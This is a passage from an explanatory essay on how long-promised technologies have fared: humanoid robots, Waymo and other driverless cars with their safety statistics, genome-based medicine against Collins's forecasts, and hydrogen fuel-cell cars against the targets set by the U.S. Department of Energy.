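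Honda stopped developing ASIMO in 2018 and ended its regular public shows in March 2022. The company had never put it on sale.

### Driverless cars, from the desert to the taxi rank

DARPA had run contests for driverless vehicles a decade earlier, and the entrants improved much faster.

| Race | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | 15 vehicles started and none finished. The best covered about 7 miles |
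| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | Five finished. Stanford University's car won in just under 7 hours |
| November 2007 | 60 miles of streets on a disused air base, with other traffic | Six of 11 finished. Carnegie Mellon's car won |

The vehicles had no remote drivers. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo, now owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

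Carmakers and technology companies then began to promise dates for driverless vehicles. Brooks has tracked twenty predictions that executives made, mostly in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, even late. In early 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised a million robotaxis by 2020, but Tesla had none that year.

Driverless cars were well funded. Brooks cites a Bloomberg estimate that companies had spent about $100 billion on them by 2022. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, that year after spending $3.6 billion. Cruise, owned by General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 with about 32 cars while losing $5 million a day. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service and then, in December 2024, disbanded the company.

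Driverless cars proved difficult because ordinary driving is a small part of the problem. A car that handles 99% of situations still meets the other 1% every day, and those situations all differ. In November 2025, a Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside Brooks's house while a nine-foot load stuck out from the truck's lift. Brooks walked toward the car to make it back up. A human driver would have seen what was happening and turned round.

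### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it operated in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo doesn't publish its fleet sizes, but Bloomberg's regional estimates add up to more than 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco (Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In September Waymo provided 1,528,823 rides in California, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October it announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

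Waymo's service still depends on people. Remote staff can look through a car's cameras and tell it what to do, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and stopped cars blocked intersections. In May 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents.

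Brooks argues that a car that needs human help is not truly self-driving, and that how often people have to intervene will decide whether the business makes money. The companies do not publish that rate. It affects their finances more than it affects passengers, since one person can look after many cars. Driving without passengers is another cost, and Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars are empty for nearly half the miles they drive in California.

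The safety record is strong. Waymo's own data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
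| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The comparison includes crashes that other drivers caused. Its main weakness is that people do not report every crash to the police, while Waymo must report almost all of its crashes to the federal regulator. Waymo raises the human figure for injuries to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. It does not adjust the figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

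The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own study with older data. Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it did 4% worse than human drivers. The researchers used judgement in choosing which crashes to count, but the close match on injuries makes it unlikely that Waymo's result comes from a method that favours it.

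### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Deaths are much harder to measure because they are rare even with human drivers. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher.

Suppose the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, testers need so many clean miles that a car with that rate would get through them by luck only 5% of the time:

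(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

When F is very small, this comes to almost exactly 3 / F. For deaths, F is 0.0000000109 per mile, so n is about 275 million miles. The same sum gives much shorter distances for commoner events:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

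A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving them before release.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance while carrying passengers. Waymo (2026) reported 220 million miles by the end of March 2026. It was adding roughly 50 million every three months, so it must have passed 275 million in July. But the required distance assumes no failures, and Waymo's cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025, both in which another vehicle struck the Waymo. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Counting only crashes that the car caused would give a lower number, but the human rate would then have to exclude blameless drivers too.

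A precise estimate would take even more driving. If a fleet's fatality rate equaled that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive until 96 people had died, or about 8.8 billion miles, to estimate the rate to within 20%. At Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, that would take more than forty years. Engineers also keep changing the software, so many of the recorded miles were driven with earlier versions.

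The launch was defensible because a few million miles are enough to estimate the rates of minor injuries and crashes, and a company that starts with a few cars in one easy suburb can learn those rates before it risks many lives. The company has to assume that a car with few minor crashes will also have few fatal ones. That is likely but not certain, since a rare software fault could kill people without causing many minor crashes first.

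The same arithmetic applies to household robots. To show with 95% confidence that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours, its maker would need 300,000 hours without a serious injury. A hundred robots working eight hours a day would take just over a year to reach that total, provided the maker didn't update the software during that time.

### What humanoids can do

The research firm Omdia estimated that makers, most of them Chinese, shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. Prices have fallen a long way. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1, about the size of ASIMO, in 2024 at around $16,000, and in October 2025 1X began taking orders for a home robot called NEO at $20,000. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, credits other industries for much of the cheap hardware. Smartphones lowered the price of cameras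 and motion sensors, electric scooters lowered the price of strong motors and batteries, and household appliances lowered the price of processors, which cost about $3.

Many of these robots go to universities, shows and companies that want to experiment. The best-documented paid work is moving plastic bins. Agility Robotics said in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved 100,000 bins at a warehouse in Georgia since mid-2024. This was a small deployment, with all the robots together moving fewer than 300 bins per working day. For homes, Brooks noted at the start of 2026 that every company's plan relied on a person operating the robot remotely, and 1X had said that its staff would guide NEO through chores it had not learned.

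For the 2015 contest, engineers programmed most of the robots' behaviours by hand. In the newer approach, people guide a robot through a task many times by remote control, and a neural network learns from these demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The same network can learn to fold a shirt and clear a table, without a separate program for each task.

The approach needs examples, and few exist. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, trained a 2024 model on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which is a little over a year of continuous movement. A person reading day and night would need around 85,000 years to read the 15 trillion fragments of text on which Meta trained its Llama 3 language model that same year. An hour of movement and an hour of reading do not hold the same amount of information, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible conversion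 between them would close the gap.

Developers try to fill the gap in training data with simulated robots and videos of people doing chores. Brooks objects that video records where hands go but not the forces they feel, so he thinks companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching robots the wrong things. He says he is confident of this for the next ten years. Simulation has worked very well for training robot legs, so it should not be dismissed entirely. But feet mostly touch hard floors, and a simulator can model that contact far more easily than fingers on a wet sponge.

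In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, an open competition, teams ran learned controllers on 50 household chores in a simulated home. The winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished chores. Scores on such tests can rise quickly, as AI benchmark results since 2025 show, but chores are easier in a simulated home than in a real one.

### Brooks against the makers

Brooks cites a humanoid maker's chief executive who said the robots would be in 10% of American households, about 13 million homes, by 2030. World shipments, which were 13,000 in 2025, would have to nearly quadruple every year for five years to reach that number, even if every robot went to an American home. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, Brooks's example of exceptionally fast growth in complex hardware, have increased by 38% a year.

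Not all makers talk this way. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that several company leaders thought the field was overhyped. One of them, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, a handheld computer that Apple launched before the technology was ready.

Brooks put dates on his own expectations in January 2018, which makes it possible to check him as well:

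| Brooks's prediction | His date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo did roughly this by the end of 2024, with remote helpers |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | 14 cities |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None by July 2026, according to Brooks |
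| The same robot as an affordable product | Not before 2035 | Still open |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Still open |
| A robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task by July 2026, according to Brooks |

His record is much better than that of the executives of 2017, but "not before" predictions are easy to get right, because they also count as correct if the thing never happens. His clearest miss was the first in the table. He disputes this because, he says, people in 2018 meant a car with no human help at all. Most passengers would say he was wrong by eight years.

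Brooks may be making the same mistake about humanoids by holding them to a stricter standard than customers do. A robot that does most of a job and calls a person for the rest could be worth buying long before one that needs no help. His company, Robust.AI, also makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids. His latest prediction, that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, will be hard to score because he attached no measure to it.

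Still, he has built humanoids since 1992 and sold thousands of them to factories, and the failures he lists are specific. He expects successful "humanoids" to have wheels, specialised grippers and perhaps three arms, which fits the evidence from 2015, when a robot that rolled on its knees beat 22 others.

### What let the car arrive first

A household robot has to touch things all day with the right force, and many of them are soft, slippery or alive, while a car only has to avoid touching things. Brooks points out that a driver has three controls (steering, power and brakes), while a humanoid may have about 80 joints to coordinate. Roads also have painted lanes, signs and written rules that kitchens lack, and companies can map them in advance.

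Cars can fail safely more often than walking robots can. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation can stop and request help, which delays the drivers behind it but seldom injures anyone, whereas a walking robot that stops balancing falls over. This is partly why remote helpers were enough to make a taxi service workable, while most of the 2015 robots had trouble finishing the course even with operators.

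Training data is also easier to collect for driving than for humanoid robots. Any car with cameras can record how a competent person steers, accelerates and brakes, for as many millions of miles as a company can afford, and every paid ride adds more. Robot makers have to pay people to create examples one at a time. A robotaxi does a single job that people already pay for, and it can work most of the day to cover the cost of its sensors. Humanoids will have to compete with dishwashers and weekly cleaners until they can do many chores.

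Even with these advantages, driverless cars took decades to develop. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. The 2007 race came twenty years after that talk. Waymo opened to the public thirteen years later, in 2020, and reached 14 cities in 2026. The main obstacle was reliability in rare situations, which $100 billion and a run of impressive demonstrations did not quickly overcome. Adding the same thirteen years to the 2015 robot contest would put the first useful household humanoids in 2028. That is probably too early, because the 2015 robots relied on remote operators, while the 2007 cars finished their course without them.

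## Medicine based on the human genome

People who forecast medicine based on the genome had much more measured progress to extrapolate from than robot makers did, because the cost of reading DNA was already falling in the 1990s. The genome is a person's full set of DNA, about three billion chemical letters. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort, set out in 1990 to read one and finished in 2003, two years early. Reading a genome has since become hundreds of thousands of times cheaper, but medicine has changed much more slowly.

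### What Collins and others forecast

When Clinton announced the first survey of the genome on 26 June 2000, he said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases", but he set no date. According to WORLD's *Humbled science*, Craig Venter, whose company Celera had raced the public project, saw the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes".

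Francis Collins gave dates for his forecasts. Six of the forecasts below come from a slide he made around 2000 and reproduced word for word in *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010). Those for 2020 come from *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* (Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, 2012), a plain-language version of a 2001 journal article. The verdicts draw partly on experts whom GEN, a biotechnology magazine, interviewed in 2021.

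| Forecast | Due | Position at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | Yes, though tests for common diseases predicted little |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of them | 2010 | Yes, such as frequent colonoscopies for people likely to get colon cancer |
| Many family doctors starting to practise genetic medicine | 2010 | Mostly no |
| Wide availability of embryo testing, and fierce debate over its limits | 2010 | Yes, in rich countries |
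| A US ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | Yes, from 2008, for health insurance and jobs |
| Unequal access, especially in poor countries | 2010 | Yes |
| Genetic prediction of drug response as standard practice for many drugs | 2020 | No, still rare |
| Gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure, mental illness and many other conditions | 2020 | Very few outside cancer and rare diseases |
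| A molecular fingerprint of every tumour, with treatment to match | 2020 | Partly. Routine for some cancers, but many tumours had no matching drug |

Collins judged in 2010 that all six forecasts in the first group had come true, "with some caveats". That was generous for the forecast about family doctors, since he also wrote that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. The last three forecasts required hardly any new medicine. The slide also left out a forecast, which GEN attributes to him, that gene therapy would succeed for a few conditions by 2010.

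In an earlier lecture, *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Collins (1999) illustrated what he hoped for with an imaginary patient, John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol who takes 15 genetic tests in 2010. His results show 2.5 times the average risk of heart disease, 4 times the average risk of colon cancer and 6 times the average risk of lung cancer. His doctor prescribes drugs matched to his genes, which bring his heart risk down to normal, and he stops smoking because of the lung result. Three of the genes in John's results were hypothetical. Collins expected researchers to find genes like them, but for most common diseases they did not exist.

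### A few common variants, or thousands

Geneticists had their early successes with diseases caused by faults in a single gene, such as cystic fibrosis. Common diseases also run in families, and many geneticists expected a manageable number of genes to be responsible for them too. Gibson (2012) defines this "common disease–common variant" hypothesis as the view that a moderate number of common variants cause most of a complex disease, each accounting for several per cent of the risk in a population. A variant is a version of the DNA at a place where people differ, often by one letter. Collins and colleagues reported that researchers expected five to ten genes to be involved in diabetes, perhaps more.

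If that had been right, a short list of variants would have sorted people into high and low risk, as it did for John, and each gene on the list would have been an obvious target for a drug. Researchers tested the idea with genome-wide association studies, which work like this:

1. They collect DNA from thousands of people with a disease and thousands without it.
2. A chip reads several hundred thousand or more common variants in each person.
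3. For each variant, they check whether it is more frequent among the people with the disease.
4. They accept a link only if chance would produce one that strong less than once in 20 million tries. With a million variants to test, a looser rule would let through many false links.

These studies did find genes for common diseases, about as soon as Collins and colleagues had expected, but the effects were small. Manolio, Collins and colleagues (2009) reported in *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases* that most of the common variants multiply a person's risk by only 1.1 to 1.5. By then, researchers had linked 18 places in the genome to type 2 diabetes, and together these explained 6% of its heritability. By 2024, they had linked more than 600.

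Natural selection is a likely reason. People with a variant that often makes them seriously ill tend to leave fewer descendants, so the variant stays rare, and the variants that become common mostly do little harm. The hypothesis was right about age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease for which five places in the genome explained half the inheritance. The disease usually starts after people have had their children, so selection does little to keep the variants that contribute to it rare.

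### Missing heritability

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation across a population that comes from genetic differences. Family studies put it at about 80% for height, which became the test case because it is easy to measure. "Missing heritability" is the gap between such an estimate and the share that known variants explain. The sources are *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, *Identification, Replication, and Fine-Mapping of Loci Associated with Adult Height* and *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022).

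| Evidence up to | People studied | Variants linked to height | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | More than 50,000 | 54 | About 5% |
| 2010 | More than 180,000 | About 180 | About 10% |
| 2022 | 5,380,080 | 12,111 | 40% |

A simple calculation shows why the last study had to be so large. On average, each of the 12,111 variants explains 40% ÷ 12,111, or about 0.0033% of the variation. Under the strict rule in step 4, a study has an even chance of detecting a variant when

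number of people ≈ 30 ÷ share of variation explained

which gives 30 ÷ 0.000033, or about 900,000 people for an average variant. The first studies were too small to find most of them.

By 2010, geneticists had worked out that the variants existed. *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of the heritability for human height* (2010) tested, in effect, whether unrelated people who shared slightly more DNA were also slightly closer in height, without searching for individual variants. Using 294,831 variants in only 3,925 people, it estimated that common variants together account for 45% of the variation in height.

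Rare variants account for much of the rest. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 British people. Across 34 traits, the genome data accounted on average for about 88% of the heritability estimated from family comparisons. The data accounted for 71% of the variation in height, compared with a family estimate of 88%, and 40% of the variation in type 2 diabetes, compared with a family estimate of 60%.

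The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that such results nearly settle the question, with heritability averaging about 30% across traits, and that shared environments probably inflate family estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* says that both camps in the old dispute think it is over but disagree about the answer.

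The height variants reported in 2022 explain 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, who made up three-quarters of the sample, but only 10–20% among other groups. A medical risk score with the same weakness would work worst for the people researchers have studied least.

### Cheaper sequencing, dearer drugs

NHGRI, the US genome institute, tracked what its laboratories spent on sequencing, the reading of DNA. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, the cost per genome fell 190,000-fold, from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $500 in 2022. At the pace of Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every two years, it would have fallen roughly 1,300-fold. Sequencing began to outpace Moore's law in January 2008, when the laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once.

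The institute's figures end in 2022, but prices have kept falling. Illumina's *Leadership perspectives* (2025) puts the company's price at around $200. Element Biosciences announced a $100 genome in February 2026 (San Diego Union-Tribune, 2026), and Ultima Genomics has since claimed $60, according to the jobs website Simplify. Companies usually quote the cost of materials for a machine run at full capacity. The institute also counted labour and equipment, but not the work of interpreting the results.

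Drug development, by contrast, became more expensive. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall overall. They called this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

| | 2001 | 2010 | Mid-2020s |
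|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sequencing a genome | $95 million | About $20,000 | $100–200 |
| New drugs per research dollar (2001 = 100) | 100 | About 50 | 50 or a little more |

The decline stopped around 2010. The FDA approved about 23 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024, but research spending also roughly doubled. The last figure in the table is a rough estimate based on those two changes.

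Scannell and colleagues partly blamed the decline in drug research efficiency on the need for each new drug to beat the good, cheap drugs already on sale. They also thought the industry overrated its ability to find drugs by testing huge numbers of chemicals against molecular targets. Genome data supplied more targets for that method, but targets that mattered in patients were scarce.

Collins expected the $1,000 genome by 2030. Illumina claimed it in 2014, but Collins had been too hopeful about the medical benefits. AI forecasts that extrapolate from computing power could likewise overestimate the resulting benefits, even if computing power grows faster than expected.

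### From a statistical link to a drug

With larger samples, researchers found the variants and mostly settled how much of a trait comes from DNA, but they learned much less about what each variant does. The 12,111 height variants lie in 7,209 stretches of DNA that cover about 21% of the genome, too much to be a useful list of drug targets.

*Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (2026) explains why researchers still do not know which variant or gene is responsible at most of these places. The effects are small. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant with no effect can be linked to a trait as strongly as the causal one beside it. Most of the linked variants also lie outside genes, in DNA that may control a gene some distance away. In 2007, for example, researchers linked variants inside a gene called *FTO* to obesity. Laboratory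 work did not suggest until 2014 and 2015 that these variants act mainly through other genes, one of them about half a million DNA letters away.

Once researchers know the mechanism, they still have to develop a drug and test it in clinical trials. A first trial usually checks safety in a few dozen people, a second looks for signs of benefit in a few hundred, and a third compares the drug with existing treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands. About one in ten drugs that enter a first trial reaches the market, and those that do take roughly ten years to get there.

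Drugs that block the protein PCSK9 show how long it can take to turn a genetic discovery into a treatment, even when the genetics is unusually clear. In 2003 French researchers found that some families with very high cholesterol had mutations in the *PCSK9* gene. By 2006 an American team had shown that people born with a disabled copy of the gene had low cholesterol and far less heart disease. That was close to a natural trial of such a drug, but the first ones reached patients only in 2015.

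In 2017, a trial that followed 27,564 patients for about two years showed that one of them, evolocumab, prevents heart attacks and strokes. Of the patients on placebo, 11.3% had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 9.8% of those on the drug. With 100 patients in each group, the difference would have been one or two people, which could easily be luck. The doctors also had to wait for the heart attacks to happen, and cheaper sequencing doesn't shorten that wait.

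### Where genomics delivered

In 2010 Collins pointed to several cancer drugs, including imatinib, which treats a leukaemia in which pieces of two chromosomes fuse and make a protein that drives the cancer. Imatinib blocks that protein. The drug is a major success for genetics but weak evidence of the genome project's value, because doctors had known about the abnormal chromosome since 1960.

Sequencing contributed more to lung cancer treatment. The drug gefitinib helped only a minority of patients, and in 2004 researchers who sequenced tumours found that most of the patients it helped had mutations in one gene, *EGFR*. Doctors now test for these mutations before choosing a treatment. But Haslam, Kim and Prasad estimated in 2021 that only about 14% of American patients with advanced cancer were eligible for a drug matched to their tumour's genes, and that about 7% would respond to one.

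Cheap sequencing has done more for prenatal testing. A pregnant woman's blood contains fragments of DNA from the placenta, which usually has the same chromosomes as the fetus. If a laboratory reads 10 million fragments, about 130,000 come from chromosome 21. In Down's syndrome the fetus has three copies of that chromosome instead of two, so if a tenth of the fragments are from the placenta, the count rises by 5%, to about 136,500. Chance alone would shift it by only a few hundred. Laboratories can run the test without knowing what any gene does, and since 2011 it has allowed many women to avoid tests that require a needle into the womb.

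Rare diseases mostly follow the old single-gene pattern. Several laboratories spent years and an estimated $50 million finding the cystic fibrosis gene, which they identified in 1989. By 2010, Collins wrote, a good graduate student could find such a gene in a few days. In large British studies, sequencing found the cause for between a quarter and two-fifths of families with an undiagnosed disorder. Most of these diagnoses do not lead to a cure, but they end years of tests and let parents learn the risk for their next child.

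### Were the forecasts wrong or early?

Joyner and Paneth argue in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true* (2019) that the benefits Collins described in 1999 never arrived. GEN called his forecasts "fairly accurate overall", though several of the experts it consulted ran companies in the field. Collins defended his forecasts in 2010 by arguing that people overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. He told HealthDay that most of the revolution lay "in the next 10 to 20 years". In *Precision Medicine in 2030* (2021), Denny and Collins again expected the coming decade to transform health care.

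Defenders of the forecast have evidence, although a forecast postponed by ten years every decade is hard to believe. Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs with genetic support for their target were 2.6 times as likely to get from first trials to approval as drugs without it. Most of these drugs still fail, but the gain is large for an industry whose main cost is failure. Drugs based on the large genetic studies of the 2020s will not finish their trials until the 2030s.

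If sequencing had been almost free in 2001, researchers might have learned five or ten years sooner that common diseases involve thousands of variants. But they would still have had to work out what the variants do and then wait for trials, so most of John's medicine would probably not have been ready by 2010.

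## Hydrogen cars

Carmakers have sold working hydrogen cars since 2014, but very few people have bought one. Drivers who wanted to give up petrol mostly chose battery cars. Of the cases so far, hydrogen cars come closest to fitting Kurzweil's view that most inventions fail because of bad timing, although hydrogen engineers also missed most of their technical targets.

### The promise of 2003

On 28 January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that the first car driven by a child born that day could run on hydrogen. The White House's *Hydrogen Fuel* (2003), a fact sheet issued that day, made the more testable promise that by 2020 hydrogen cars would be a practical and affordable choice for large numbers of Americans. Bush proposed spending $1.2 billion over five years, $720 million of it new money, mainly to reduce US dependence on foreign oil.

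The U.S. Department of Energy had planned to decide in 2030 whether hydrogen car technology was ready for companies to commercialise, but its *Hydrogen Posture Plan* (2004) moved the decision up to 2015. By then engineers were to have a fuel cell that cost as little as $30 per kilowatt and lasted 5,000 hours, or about 150,000 miles of driving.

Experts disputed the schedule from the start. The National Research Council's *The Hydrogen Economy* (2004), a review the department had requested, called its near-term milestones for cars "unrealistically aggressive". Fuel cells cost 10 to 20 times too much and wore out too soon, and no tank held enough hydrogen for an acceptable range. The review judged that the fuel cell and tank together would have to cost less than $100 per kilowatt before the cars were a plausible product, and that reaching that cost would take at least a decade. It also warned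 that battery cars might become the better choice if batteries improved dramatically. RAND, as described earlier, rated hydrogen cars highly unlikely by 2020.

The carmakers were more confident. *Hydrogen Fuel Initiative* (2008), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, reports that Chrysler, Ford and General Motors each planned to spend $6–10 billion on hydrogen cars between 2006 and 2015.

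### How a fuel-cell car works

A hydrogen car has an electric motor, like a battery car, but it makes its electricity on board:

1. Hydrogen flows from a high-pressure tank to one side of a thin plastic membrane.
2. A platinum coating splits each hydrogen atom into a proton and an electron.
3. The membrane lets the protons through but blocks the electrons, which have to travel round it through a wire. This current powers the motor.
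4. On the far side, the protons and electrons combine with oxygen from the air to form water, the only exhaust.

A fuel cell that turned all of the hydrogen's energy into electricity would produce 1.25 volts. *Durability-Adjusted Fuel Cell System Cost* (Kleen and Padgett, 2021), written for the Energy Department, assesses a design in which each cell produces about 0.68 volts at full power. Each cell converts about 54% of the energy (0.68 ÷ 1.25) into electricity and loses the rest as heat. Cells are slightly more efficient when the car is cruising gently.

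More energy is lost before the hydrogen reaches the car. To make hydrogen without fossil fuels, producers use electricity to split water (electrolysis). The table tracks 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a wind farm to the wheels of each kind of car.

| Step | Hydrogen car | Energy left | Battery car | Energy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines | Keeps 92% | 92 | Keeps 92% | 92 |
| Electrolysis, or charging the battery | 75% | 69 | 90% | 83 |
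| Compressing and chilling the gas | 90% | 62 | Not needed | 83 |
| Fuel cell, or discharging the battery | 58% | 36 | 90% | 75 |
| Motor | 90% | 32 | 90% | 67 |

The electrolysis figure comes from The Conversation, and the power-line loss comes from a consultants' study reported in InsideEVs' *Battery Electric Vs Hydrogen Fuel Cell*. The fuel-cell and battery figures come from *Synergies of sector coupling and transmission reinforcement* (2018), a model of Europe's energy system. The compression and motor figures are round estimates.

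On these numbers, a battery car goes about twice as far as a hydrogen car on the same electricity. *Mobility from Renewable Electricity*, which used data on products already for sale, also found a factor of two. *What kind of juice?*, from the Swiss research institute PSI, puts the battery car's efficiency at about 60% and the hydrogen car's at about 25%, a factor of nearly two and a half. Better fuel cells cannot close the gap, because even one with no losses would raise the hydrogen car's total only from 32 to 56.

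These losses became a serious disadvantage for the hydrogen car only once battery cars could use the same electricity directly. Petrol cars also waste most of the energy in their fuel, but they have sold well for a century because petrol was cheap and easy to carry.

### Targets and results

The targets below come from the GAO audit and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Targets for On-Board Hydrogen Storage Systems*. The latest storage results come from *Onboard Type IV Compressed Hydrogen Storage System* (Simmons, Hulvey and Celestine, 2025).

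| Measure | Target for 2010 | Target for 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cell cost per kilowatt, at 500,000 units a year | $45 | $30 | $53 in 2015 |
| Fuel-cell life on the road | 5,000 hours | 5,000 hours | 3,900 hours in 2015 |
| Hydrogen as a share of the storage system's weight | 6% | 9% | About 4% in 2015, 5% in the latest estimate |
| Energy stored per litre | 1.5 kWh | 2.7 kWh | 0.8 kWh in 2015, 0.9 in the latest estimate |
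| Storage cost per kWh, at 100,000 units a year for the results | $4 | $2 | About $19 in 2015, $13 in the latest estimate |
| Driving range | 250 miles (by 2008) | 300 miles | Met by 2015 |

Storage fell furthest short of its target. At 700 times atmospheric pressure, a litre of hydrogen gas contains only about 1.3 kilowatt-hours, half the 2015 target, even before allowing for the thickness of the tank. Liquid hydrogen would not have met the target either. Meeting it required a new material that could hold hydrogen more densely than liquid hydrogen and release it on demand. Officials told the GAO in 2008 that this needed a fundamental breakthrough, which never came in a form that carmakers could use. Carmakers got round this conceptual bottleneck by designing cars to fit large tanks. The storage system that Simmons and colleagues describe weighs 109 kilograms and delivers 5.6 kilograms of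 hydrogen.

The $53-per-kilowatt figure makes fuel cells look closer to their cost target than they were. It is a projection for a factory that makes 500,000 systems a year, and no such factory has ever existed. The U.S. Department of Energy estimated that the fuel cell in Toyota's hydrogen car, the Mirai, cost about $165 per kilowatt when Toyota was making about 3,000 a year. At that cost, an 80-kilowatt system comes to $13,200, compared with $4,240 at the projected cost.

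Kleen and Padgett also estimated costs that include making a fuel cell last 8,000 hours. At 100,000 units a year, this projected cost fell from $481 per kilowatt in 2006 to $76 in 2020. Some of that fall is an artefact, because Kleen and Padgett attribute the apparent rise in fuel-cell life to longer driving records, not better technology. Adding a tank brings the total to about $104, or very roughly $80 in 2004 money. That is below the National Research Council's $100 threshold for a plausible product, but above the $50 it thought necessary for the cars to spread without subsidies or mandates. A carmaker could reach that cost only if it were already selling 100,000 cars a year.

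### Drivers waiting for stations

Few people will buy a hydrogen car without filling stations, and few companies will build stations without cars to use them. Spencer Abraham, Bush's energy secretary, described this problem in February 2003 and proposed developing the cars and the fuel network in parallel.

If a station must sell 500 kilograms of hydrogen a day to cover its costs, it needs about 900 regular customers. A car that travels 12,000 miles a year uses about 200 kilograms, or a little over half a kilogram a day. Until the station has that many customers, somebody has to pay for its losses. The GAO reported that a national network would cost tens of billions of dollars over several decades after 2015.

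California is the only US state with a real network of hydrogen stations, and it has spent public money on them for years. *Webinar Recap* (2026), from the Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership, an industry group, reports that the state had 42 open stations in October 2026. Americans have bought or leased a little over 19,000 hydrogen cars since 2012. If all of those cars were still on the road in California, each station would have about 450 customers, half the number in the example.

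Battery cars had a much milder version of this problem. Most early buyers could charge at home overnight from the existing grid, so they needed public chargers only for long trips.

### The attempted cut and the collapse in sales

In May 2009 Steven Chu, President Obama's energy secretary, proposed cutting the Department of Energy's hydrogen budget by more than half and ending most of its work on hydrogen cars. He doubted that the country would switch to them within twenty years. Congress restored the money. Some of that year's economic stimulus also went to fuel cells for forklifts and backup power. According to the department's *Accomplishments and Progress*, industry then ordered more than 3,500 fuel-cell forklifts without the department's help.

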